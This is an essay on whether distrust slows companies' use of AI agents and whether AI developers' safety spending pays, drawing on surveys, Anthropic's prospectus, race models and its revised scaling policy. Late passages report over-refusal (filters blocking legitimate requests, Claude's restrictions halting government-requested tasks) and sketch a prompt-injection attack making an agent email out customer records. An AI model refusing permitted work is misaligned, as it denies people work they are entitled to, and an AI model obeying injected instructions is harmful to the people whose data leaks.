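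A company may also have to use an agent before it has any good grounds for trusting it. In the same example, the company could drop the reviewer once the agent's failure rate fell below 3.3%. How would it find out? If the true rate were higher than that, a run of 90 cases without a failure would have less than a 5% chance of happening. So the company needs about 90 clean cases in a row, each with a $15 review, before it can be reasonably confident. If a failure costs $2,000, the permitted failure rate falls to about 0.8% and the company needs about 360. (This assumes that the cases are alike and that the seller doesn't update the agent halfway through.)

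Companies therefore use AI under supervision before they trust it, and let it work unsupervised after they do. The two sides of the dispute may both be describing this sequence but using "adoption" to mean different parts of it.

Many companies lack the means to learn in this way. *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (Palmer, 2026) reported a Cisco survey of 2,050 IT and engineering staff. Although 85% thought it important to see when AI makes things up, only 58% said their organisation could monitor for it effectively, and 38% said nobody was clearly responsible for monitoring AI. If nobody counts an agent's mistakes, a company can use it on thousands of cases without learning whether to trust it.

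### Other things that hold companies back

Even if companies aren't using AI as much as they could, distrust may not be the reason. In the EMA survey, which was conducted for a security company, 30% of agent pilots had stalled. Security was a major factor in 48.5% of those stalls, or about 15% of all pilots. The other stalls had other main causes.

One likely cause is the work of reorganising a business around AI. The NC Department of Commerce found that most businesses using AI had made no operational changes to support it, such as new workflows or staff training. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries about their own firms. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. Young argues that, now that agents are easy to build and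 use, companies are limited by whether anybody's work changes. He also cites a preliminary MIT finding that 95% of generative AI pilots had no measurable effect on profit, but treats the number as a rough indication because accounts of its method vary.

Poor data are another obstacle. British firms were spending more on AI than ever but still thought their data were holding them back (Hale, 2026, *UK firms are spending more on AI than ever before*). That fits AvePoint's finding that poorly organised data delayed simple assistants about as long as agents. But this problem is hard to separate from trust, because an agent makes more mistakes when it works from bad records, and a company that knows its records are bad has good reason to distrust the agent.

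In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* reported that companies were also alarmed by their AI bills. An AI consultant told Axios that one client's finance chief had accidentally spent half a billion dollars in a month on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. That story is second-hand and the company is unnamed, but Axios also cited a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, in which 40% had cut costs by less than 10% with AI. If companies overspend in this way, distrust is hardly stopping them from using AI.

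Kharazian found that the average price of a million tokens, the small pieces of text that AI developers charge by, later fell 21% in a month. Total AI spending by Ramp's customers still rose 1.65% in October because they used more AI.

A high price should keep companies from using agents at all, while distrust should keep them using agents under supervision. In the worked example, if a run costs $20 instead of $2, a reviewed agent must succeed 85% of the time to be worth using, up from 67%. But the success rate above which the company should drop the reviewer stays at 96.7%, because the company pays for the run with or without a reviewer.

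### Broad use with little delegation

People who think trust determines how fast companies adopt AI can accept nearly all of these figures, because the figures count how many companies use AI, not how heavily they rely on it. The Census counts a business as a user if it asks a chatbot to polish its adverts, and writing and editing is the most common task for which workers at the surveyed businesses use generative AI. Surveys about agents can define use just as loosely. In Okta's survey, 92% of executives said their organisation made moderate or widespread use of AI agents, but the question gave Microsoft Copilot, an assistant that often just drafts text, as an example of an autonomous system.

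Measures that better reflect how deeply companies use AI are much lower. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions, and 66% used it only to help with tasks that people still did. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. *AI trust fails to keep pace with rate of adoption* (Alsop, 2026) covers a UK industry survey in which 64% of organisations used AI but only about 24% had built it into core decisions. Kharazian found that, in Ramp's data, 1% of businesses account for 80% of business spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, while the median firm spends $16.32 per employee a month.

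The Cloud Security Alliance found that 53% of organisations let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and had people review riskier actions. Only 13% ran agents fully autonomously. Companies that decided task by task what to delegate would divide work this way, so the finding is some of the best survey evidence for the trust view. In the same survey, 65% of organisations had had an incident.

Payment and usage data suggest the same. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, reasoned that agents working without human direction would keep working at weekends. But Sunday's share of the tokens used by Ramp's customers fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to Sunday's 6.5% share of card transactions. He concluded that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours. This result is stronger evidence than it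 would be from an average sample, because the heaviest spenders are mostly venture-backed technology and finance companies, which are the most likely to have automated their work.

The Sunday test can miss some delegation, however. An agent that pays invoices without approval may have nothing to do on a Sunday because no invoices arrive. Sunday use can also grow while its share of total use falls. If total use tripled over those months, Sunday use nearly doubled. Spending on customer service also shows signs of change. Customer service and support teams made up 13.3% of the AI spending that Kharazian could assign to a department in October, up from 0.8% in June. He suggests that these teams may be buying chatbots for customers, but the spending data don't show whether the chatbots only answer questions or also issue refunds.

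Agents' logs would provide better data on depth. The most useful figure would be the share of an agent's actions that went through without a person's approval, weighted by the money or records at stake. It would also help to know how often staff reversed those actions, and whether companies raised or lowered the agents' limits over time. Companies' current usage dashboards don't measure these things. Microsoft's counts anyone who has used Copilot once in the past 28 days as an active user, as Young notes. He proposes using logs to track how far a group of staff has changed the way it works. That would measure people's habits better, but he has tested it only on invented data. The Census Bureau could fill part of the gap by asking businesses whether they let AI complete any transactions without a person's approval, and up to what sum.

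## The view that investment in safety pays for itself

If distrust limits how much work companies give to AI agents, a developer whose agents deserve more trust should be able to sell more. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is the best-known developer to argue this. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2020, partly because they thought OpenAI was putting commercial products ahead of safety. In *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that "businesses value trust and reliability" and described "synergies" between Anthropic's safety work and building models that large companies want.

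### The race to the top

Proponents argue that companies prefer AI they can trust, and that safety work makes AI more trustworthy in ways buyers notice. A developer that does this work would therefore win more business, and its rivals would do the same work to win it back. Competition would then make the whole industry safer.

Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". Fortune (2025) reported that Amodei contrasts it with a "race to the bottom", in which companies release products as fast as they can, regardless of the risks. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists starting a race to the top among the company's values and adds that "the market agrees". In Time's *Inside Anthropic*, Amodei argues that competing in the market can start such a race. A cautious developer that sold nothing would give its rivals no commercial reason to copy it.

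Amodei's main example of copying is the responsible scaling policy, a developer's commitment to stricter security as its models become more dangerous. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a Council on Foreign Relations interview, he said that Anthropic published the first one and the other companies followed within a few months. The timing suggests imitation, but it doesn't show that buyers caused it, since rivals may have been responding to governments, journalists or their own staff.

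A written policy is also easy to copy. In the same interview, Amodei said that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, shortly before ChatGPT came out, and that he thought this had "real commercial consequences". A rival would need a much stronger reason to copy that delay. Anthropic also seems to limit how far it will hold back. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the company's prospectus that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but won't slow the advance of the most capable models unless the whole industry does.

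Copying can also take away the leader's reward, because a leader whose rivals catch up at once has paid for the work and gained no customers. The leader profits if rivals never catch up, but then the rest of the industry gets no safer. So the argument holds only if rivals copy the leader slowly enough for it to earn something first.

Once every developer has caught up on safety, it no longer earns any of them extra profit, but each still has a reason to keep investing in it because stopping would lose it customers. Every seller has to pay for safety and passes some of the cost on to buyers. Kate Jensen, who heads Anthropic's Americas operation, told Kahn that a model doing what the customer asks had always been "table stakes" for the company.

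### How safety could bring in money

A safer product can win customers who would otherwise have bought from a rival or not at all. Nick Johnston, who leads technology partnerships at Salesforce, told Kahn that Salesforce's customers, especially in finance and healthcare, had pushed it towards Anthropic because they felt Anthropic's model was more secure. This is better evidence than most survey answers because it concerns an actual decision, although Salesforce is Anthropic's partner. The gain could be larger in regulated industries. The company in Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues' interviews that couldn't deploy its safety-analysis agents lacked documented limits on their behaviour. A developer that could supply those limits would have had little competition for the sale.

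Existing customers may also give a more trustworthy agent more work. In the earlier example, a success is worth $50, a failure costs $500 and a run costs $2. Suppose the company has 1,000 cases a day but its reviewers can check only 200. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time, each unchecked case loses the company $7 on average, so the company gives the agent only the 200 cases its reviewers can check. At 92%, each unchecked case earns $4 on average, so the company gives the agent all 1,000. If the $2 per run goes to the developer, its sales to this customer rise from $400 a day to $2,000.

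An improvement from 80% to 90% would have added nothing, because the agent would still have been limited to 200 cases. The customer must also believe that the agent has improved. A developer with thousands of customers would see smoother gains, because customers differ in their costs and thresholds.

Trust can also keep customers after bad news. In the earlier example, the company that heard of a competitor's leak dropped the weaker agent but kept the better one. The better agent's developer might still have sold fewer runs, because someone now had to check them.

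Finally, fewer incidents mean fewer lawsuits and less compensation to pay. How much the developer saves depends on its contracts. If a contract limits the developer's liability to a month's fees, the customer bears most of the loss from an incident, and the developer saves little by preventing one.

Some safety research also improves the product directly. Alignment research tries to make a model act as people intend, so a company whose agent ignores its refund policy has an alignment problem. Kahn notes that businesses care about alignment and about interpretability, the study of how a model produces its outputs. Interpretability took longer to pay off, and a developer that judged research by next year's sales would have dropped it. Amodei told the CFR audience that it had no commercial value for about the first four years that Anthropic worked on it.

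### What keeps a seller honest

Buyers can't see most of a developer's safety work, so a developer with a good reputation could cut that work and charge the same prices until something went wrong. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) examines when the prospect of repeat business is enough to stop a seller from doing this.

According to Klein and Leffler, the price must be far enough above the seller's recoverable costs that it would lose more in future profits than it gained by cutting quality. Suppose that trust earns a developer an extra profit of P a year, starting next year, and that the developer discounts future money at a yearly rate r. If the extra profit would otherwise continue indefinitely, it is worth P/r today. The developer keeps its quality up if

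P/r > G,

where G is the one-off gain from cutting quality.

If P is $30m after paying for the safety work, and r is 10%, the future profits are worth $300m. A developer that saved $40m by cutting its safety work would lose far more than that if customers found out and stopped paying extra.

Small changes can reverse this result. If customers have only a one-in-ten chance of ever finding out, the expected loss is $30m and cutting pays. Cutting also pays if the developer expects a rival's better model to take its customers in a year or so, because it then has only about one year's extra profit to lose. A price war has a similar effect by shrinking P. Cheaper AI could therefore weaken a developer's reason to be careful even if its customers still valued safety just as much.

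Klein and Leffler's condition also makes it rational for a seller to spend on advertising and on assets that are worth little outside its business. The seller can earn that money back only by keeping its customers, so buyers can take the spending as a sign that it will keep its promises. A reputation for caution works the same way, because Anthropic has more to lose from a careless accident than a developer that never claimed to be careful.

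### What a safety programme has to earn

Whether a developer should start a safety programme is a budgeting question. A hypothetical developer has $1bn in yearly revenue and makes 60 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales. A safety programme would cost it $40m a year and cut the yearly chance of a serious incident from 10% to 6%. An incident would cost it $220m.

The programme avoids an average loss of $8.8m a year (4% of $220m). Extra sales have to cover the remaining $31.2m of its cost. At 60 cents of profit per dollar of sales, the developer needs $52m in extra sales, or 5.2% of its revenue. If the programme also delays a product and loses the developer $30m in sales, it needs $82m in extra sales. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

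| Assumption | Extra sales needed to break even |
|---|---|
| As described | $52m |
| The programme also costs $30m in delayed sales | $82m |
| The margin is 40% | $78m |
| The programme cuts the chance of an incident only to 8% | $59m |
| An incident costs $1bn | None |

The last row shows how little the avoided incidents contribute in the original example. They would pay for the programme by themselves only if one incident cost a full year's revenue. Nearly four-fifths of the return has to come from customers who buy more because the developer is safer. (The $220m should already include any customers who would leave after an incident, so the developer mustn't count them again as extra sales.)

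The result depends heavily on the developer's size. If an incident always costs 22% of a year's revenue and the programme costs $40m regardless of the developer's size, the avoided losses cover the programme once yearly revenue reaches about $4.5bn. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was almost $4.6bn, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). A fixed cost is plausible for work done once per model, such as training it to resist prompt injection, but less plausible for monitoring customers' use, which grows with the number of customers. Large developers should still find safety easier to pay for than small ones do.

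Delay is harder to budget for than salaries because nobody knows how much a developer would have sold while it waited. Fortune's *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (2026) reports that Amodei has admitted Anthropic struggles to balance safety with commercial pressure. The calculation also counts only the developer's own losses, not harm to others.

### What Anthropic told investors

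In October 2026, Anthropic filed a prospectus, the document that a company publishes before it first sells shares to the public. On the cover of the prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic describes itself as a public benefit corporation, a legal form that it calls "consistent with our commitment to" AI safety and responsibility. It must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people whom its conduct affects. A company with that duty might spend on safety even at a loss, so Anthropic's spending is weak evidence that safety pays.

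Anthropic also uses the prospectus to explain why it thinks businesses choose Claude. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports that the prospectus presents Claude as built to follow written rules about safety and honesty. The things it lists that might put businesses off include confident wrong answers, changing usage limits and the retirement of older models. The last two affect whether a customer can depend on the supplier from month to month, which has little to do with whether the model is safe.

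Anthropic warns investors that an incident could cost it a great deal. According to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, Anthropic considers it unclear whether the liability limits in its contracts would hold up, or when an agent's actions would legally bind the company using it. Some of its agreements with outside evaluators leave it with unlimited liability for certain third-party claims. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a warning that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. If the liability limits failed, preventing incidents would save Anthropic much more than if they held. However, companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings are little evidence of how likely such losses are.

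One of the warnings suggests that caution doesn't always earn customers' trust. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic is fighting the designation in court. Nolan reports that the company warned that, however the case ends, the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts. Some buyers may admire the refusal, but others, especially those that sell to the government, may worry that they could suddenly have to stop using Anthropic's models.

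*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.96bn from the amended prospectus of 2 November, about 12 times the $1.38bn of a year earlier. More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months, and about 250 had brought in at least $10m. Net revenue retention was about 900%, which means that customers who were already buying Claude a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much. If Anthropic calculates retention on the same revenue as the quarterly figures, those customers account for roughly three-quarters of current sales.

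The 900% figure is what people who think safety pays would expect if customers gave a trusted agent more and more work. But it doesn't show whether the extra work ran without approval, and it gives almost no information about how many customers left. If customers who provided a fifth of last year's revenue had all left, the rest would have produced the same 900% by spending a little over 11 times as much as they did last year, instead of nine times.

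Anthropic's customers can quickly cut their usage if they lose trust in its agents. Usage-based sales made up 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, Franzen reports, and much of its revenue comes without a long-term commitment. Anthropic has also committed to about $895bn of future spending, nearly all of it on computing. By Klein and Leffler's argument, that should give it more reason to avoid losing customers, unless it could pass the computing capacity on to another company.

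### Other explanations for the growth

Anthropic's sales may have grown this fast for reasons other than safety. Even Kahn, whose profile presents safety as a selling point, concludes that companies have chosen Claude largely because it does better than its rivals at tasks they care about, above all coding. The design-software company Figma chose it for a new product because of the code it generated. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, switched to Claude in parts of its office software because Claude was better with spreadsheets and presentations. Amazon's cloud business had built Claude into its services, so many companies could use it through a supplier they already had. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* credits Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on companies as customers.

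Coding also requires relatively little trust from buyers, because programmers can test code before they use it. If trust were the main cause of the growth, buyers should also spend heavily on tasks where mistakes are hard to catch. But according to Rijo, employers pay an average of less than $75 a month for each user of Claude's enterprise product who doesn't write code.

Price also matters, although its effect has changed. In late 2025, rivals' models were much cheaper than Claude, but Kahn found that most companies would pay more for even slightly better accuracy on essential tasks. Customers were paying this premium for accuracy, although it looks like the one in Klein and Leffler's condition. Claude has since become cheaper. Anthropic told investors that Claude Opus 5.5 had cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5.

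Ability is hard to separate from trust, because it is one of the qualities that make an agent trustworthy. A coding agent that gets better at following instructions becomes both more useful and safer. To know whether safety investment pays for itself, we would need to know how much of that improvement came from safety work and how much would have come anyway from training a more capable model.

Anthropic's growth slowed sharply in the third quarter of 2026, which offers a rough test of this view. Revenue grew by 47%, after 144% in the second quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600m. If customers had used just as much at the old prices, growth would have been about 52%, so lower prices explain little of the slowdown.

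Mowshowitz blames the slowdown mainly on the quality of Anthropic's models relative to its rivals'. He writes that people disliked several versions of Claude Opus and that Anthropic struggled in the quarter relative to OpenAI and others. He also mentions problems with data retention in Anthropic's Fable model, and claims that customers use less AI in the summer. The data retention problems do involve trust, because a company that sends its records to a developer has reason to care how long the developer keeps them. But if he is right about the main cause, sales respond strongly to quality, and a reputation for safety didn't protect Anthropic from the slowdown.

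That reputation may still have helped. Quarterly revenue rose by $5.4bn during what Mowshowitz calls a rough patch, and trust might have kept some customers who would otherwise have moved to OpenAI. Sales also don't fully measure demand, because Anthropic has at times sought more computing capacity than cloud providers would supply. It spent $5bn in the third quarter on expensive short-term capacity. A developer that can't serve all its existing customers gains little revenue from extra trust until it gets more capacity.

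Another problem is that a safety programme could pay for itself several times over, or lose money every year, without visibly changing the total revenue of a company growing as fast as Anthropic. The hypothetical developer needed safety to add 5.2% to its sales. Anthropic's revenue was growing by that much about every 12 days, even at the slower rate of the third quarter.

Purchasing records would be more useful. Many large buyers compare several products before choosing one, and the informative cases are those where two products had similar test results and prices but differed in the security review. If buyers usually chose the safer product, its developer could estimate how many sales it owed to safety. Changes over time could also help. Suppose a developer improved an existing model's defence against prompt injection without changing its abilities or price. If banks and hospitals then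 increased their use faster than customers with less to lose, safety would be a likely cause.

Companies that use agents from several developers could provide the clearest evidence. For example, a retailer might let one agent refund up to $500 without approval but limit another, which is just as accurate and costs the same, to $50. If the retailer's staff could trace the difference to the two developers' safety records, the first developer could work out what its record was worth from the additional refunds its agent handled.

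## The view that the market pays for too little safety

A company that pays more for a safe agent is mainly protecting its own business. People who think the market pays for too little safety accept that such customers exist, but argue that a developer can satisfy them and still spend much less on safety than would be best for everyone its AI affects.

### Harm to outsiders

In the earlier example, a $40m safety programme cut a developer's yearly chance of a serious incident by four percentage points and saved it $8.8m a year on average, so it needed $52m in extra sales to break even. If an incident would also cost outsiders $1bn, perhaps because criminals use the developer's model to attack hospitals, the programme would save outsiders $40m a year on average (4% of $1bn), but the developer would receive none of it.

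Altogether, the programme prevents $48.8m of losses a year for $40m, so it is worth having even if it attracts no customers. But a developer that expects only $30m in extra sales from it will not fund it.

AI already harms people and organisations that weren't parties to its sale. Criminals have misused Claude in fraud schemes, and cybersecurity researchers say that someone recently used it to steal Mexican government data. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, criticises Anthropic for worrying too much about future catastrophes and too little about the harm that AI does now.

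Courts could close the gap by making developers pay for outsiders' losses. If the developer in the example had to pay the whole $1bn, it would start the programme even if it expected no extra sales. But the economist Steven Shavell showed in 1986 that liability works only partly when the damage exceeds a firm's assets. Because the firm can't lose more than it owns, it takes too little care and may also do too much of the risky activity.

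If the developer had only $600m left to pay claims after an incident, liability would make the programme worth another $24m a year to it instead of $40m, and the total of $32.8m would fall short of the cost. If the possible harm to outsiders rose to $10bn, the programme would save them $400m a year, but the developer would still gain only $24m a year from lower liability. A measure that reduced the damage from $10bn to $2bn without making an incident less likely would be worth nothing to the developer, since either sum would bankrupt it.

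This problem is smaller for a rich developer. Anthropic had about $131bn on hand before its share sale, by Mowshowitz's count, and could pay for most incidents. The problem is worst for small developers and for catastrophes. Insurance might help, because an insurer that charged careless developers more would give them a reason to take care. But, as Anthropic warned investors, insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Liability also has little effect if victims can't prove which model the attackers used.

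Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus covers AI's risks to shareholders but not to everyone else. He wants Anthropic to publish a second document about the risks to the public. He and the charity Oxfam have compiled a register of 103 AI risks that identifies who was harmed, including a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged. His examples come from across the industry, so they don't show how much harm Anthropic's own products do. He also points out that Anthropic tells investors its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". Liability could therefore make developers more careful but less willing to talk about dangers.

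People who think safety pays can reasonably reply that many of these harms also hurt the customer. If an attacker tricks a retailer's agent into emailing out shoppers' records, the shoppers are outsiders, but the retailer faces lawsuits and lost business, so it will pay for an agent that resists the trick. This reply works when the customer also stands to lose from the harm, but not for the attack on the hospital, where the customer is the criminal.

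They can also point to Anthropic's duty, as a public benefit corporation, to weigh the interests of people its conduct affects. Under the terms in its prospectus, investors have little power to object. An independent trust generally elects most of the board, and a company owned by the co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. This structure may well lead Anthropic to protect outsiders at a loss. But if developers need an unusual legal form to do so, the market by itself is paying too little for safety.

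### Racing

A cautious developer can also fall behind its rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

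A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The paper calls e "enmity", and it measures how much the teams mind losing to each other. A high μ means the race depends more on skill than on cutting corners.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/μ on average. The cost is a greater risk of disaster if it wins, which comes to ε/n because each team has a 1/n chance of winning. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

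s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. Adding rivals lowers the cost of cutting safety, because each team is less likely to be the one that wins, but doesn't change the gain. So teams become less careful.

The paper also solves the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Its formulas give these chances of disaster when e is 0.5:

| What teams know | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 5 | Five teams, μ = 5 |
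|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More rivals usually mean more danger. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are five teams. Knowing more about capabilities is more dangerous than knowing nothing about them, which is a problem for an industry that publishes its test scores.

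Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches a different result about the number of developers. In his model, any developer can cause the catastrophe, not just the winner, so the least careful one sets the risk for everybody. The others then gain nothing by holding back, and all of them become as reckless as the most reckless one is willing to be. The risk is highest with two developers, as long as they care less about winning than about avoiding catastrophe, because a small advantage is less likely to decide the winner when there are more of them. The number of developers is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous a race is. The models agree more closely that the danger is greatest when a small lead, gained by cutting safety, is likely to decide the contest.

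Neither model includes customers who prefer safer products, an omission that people who think safety pays would raise first. Suppose this preference offsets half of the lead a team loses by being safe, so that its score is c − s/2. With μ = 1, five teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, then choose a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 20%. If the preference offset the whole loss, no team would have a reason to cut safety.

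An AI developer that comes second can also still sell its models, so developers aren't competing for a single prize, and rivals can talk to each other. In *AI races*, an unpublished article, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that a race to very low safety is unlikely because every developer would prefer some alternative, such as an agreement to publish safety research or even a lottery to decide who drops out.

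But some developers may think a lead would last. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company plans to have AI improve AI and will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Investors may add to the pressure. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised them to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its most capable models.

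### Anthropic's change of policy

In February 2026, Anthropic weakened a safety promise for a reason much like the one in these models. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The new version dropped the implied promise to pause. Futurism reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time the company didn't think it made sense to make "unilateral commitments… if competitors are blazing ahead".

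Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) argues that if one developer paused while the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with one has contained the risk of catastrophe and Anthropic's own safeguards fall short of theirs. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases but doesn't commit to it.

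Khlaaf calls the change a "strategic announcement to show that they're open for business". Williams and Freund are more sympathetic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. They note that the old policy already had an escape clause for when competitors took fewer precautions, and that Anthropic hasn't removed any existing safeguard. The old promise also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, because admitting it could have meant an expensive pause. Still, they worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

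The episode also offers mixed evidence for the race to the top. Rivals copied Anthropic's first policy, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that now have a similar one. Anthropic (2026) also found that it could put its current protections against chemical and biological misuse in place without waiting for anyone else. It doubts that it could do the same for the next levels, one of which might require security against the most capable state hackers. A report by the think tank RAND called that "currently not possible".

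Competition seems to have spread the precautions that one developer could afford alone. Anthropic is asking for collective action on the more expensive ones, which is roughly what people who think the market pays too little for safety would predict. Its new policy does keep a small race to the top, since Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguard if that safeguard is better and Anthropic could adopt it at similar cost.

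### Safety measures that customers dislike

Some precautions make the product worse for paying customers. When Anthropic first released its Mythos and Fable models, customers complained about the cost, having to share data, and refusals of legitimate requests. Anthropic released updated versions in September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reports that the new versions would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, and that some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interruptions per session. Anthropic had originally required customers to let it store their data so it could check for misuse, but it introduced a system meant to monitor use without storing the data.

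Wrong refusals are hard to avoid because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a filter catches 95% of these while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. In a million requests, it stops 95 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so about 99% of the people it blocks have done nothing wrong. Those people complain, while the people protected by the 95 correct refusals never learn that they were protected.

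An 85% cut would leave about 1,500 wrong refusals. If Anthropic achieved its cut with a more accurate filter, customers gained and outsiders lost nothing. If it simply made the filter more lenient, more dangerous requests now get through. The percentages fit either explanation, so we'd need to know how many dangerous requests the filter caught before and after to tell which is right.

The best reply from people who think safety pays is that complaints like these pay for better engineering. A developer that can tell a biology student from a bioterrorist, or monitor use without keeping records, has something to sell, and its safeguards are also more likely to survive. Nor did competition push every developer towards leniency at once. In the same week, OpenAI said it would limit its Astra model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, and warned that its safeguards might pause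 or stop legitimate work. (Axios notes that Anthropic was much closer to selling shares.)

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War is a more extreme case. They disagreed over contract terms that barred the use of Claude for autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. The department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars the military and its contractors from using Claude, and on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the court's finding that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. According to *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (ABC News, 2026), the majority accepted that the restrictions and the contract dispute could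 make Claude unreliable in military operations.

The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law didn't treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk. Another federal judge, Rita Lin, had ruled against the government in a related case in August, and her ruling was still in effect when the appeals court decided. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that Anthropic has asked for a rehearing by the full court, which had not decided whether to grant one by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

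For a buyer in the middle of a task, a model that refuses on principle is as unreliable as one that breaks down. The limit on surveillance protects people who are not party to the contract, and in this case the buyer wanted it removed.

We can't generalise much from one buyer that can blacklist its suppliers, though. Judge Lin found that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it, a motive most customers don't have. Few companies want to run mass surveillance, so few would notice the limit. Anthropic's revenue kept growing fast despite the dispute. But the company evidently expects more such trouble. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the prospectus warns of worse treatment in government contracts because of the company's public positions, and that the company expects to keep taking such positions.

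### Shared reputation

One developer's failure can also make buyers trust every developer less. In the earlier example, a company brought back the reviewer for its own agent because of a leak at a competitor, though the agent's developer may have had nothing to do with the leak.

Suppose that five developers of equal size sell agents that buyers can't tell apart. After a serious incident at any one of them, companies buy less from all five, which costs each developer $200m in profit, or $1bn in total. A developer that reduces its own yearly chance of an incident by four percentage points saves the group an average of $40m a year, but only $8m of that is its own. If the precaution costs $30m a year, no developer will take it alone. If all five take it, each pays $30m a year and saves $40m.

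Developers in this position would benefit from agreeing on a standard. But each would be $22m better off if it skipped the precaution while the others paid for it, so somebody has to check that they all comply. Anthropic's policy favours having outside bodies judge each developer's case that its models are safe, with voluntary auditing first and probably regulation later. Williams and Freund reply that if this is really a collective action problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

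A standard that developers set to protect their sales would cover the failures that frighten buyers, such as leaked records, but it might do much less about failures that buyers don't think about. A developer that buyers recognise as safer also needs a standard less, because it may gain customers when a rival fails.

### What customers can see

Customers notice whether an agent does what they ask, stays available, and keeps their data private. They are much less likely to notice whether a hostile government could steal the model or whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon, so a developer could neglect protections against these risks for years without losing a sale.

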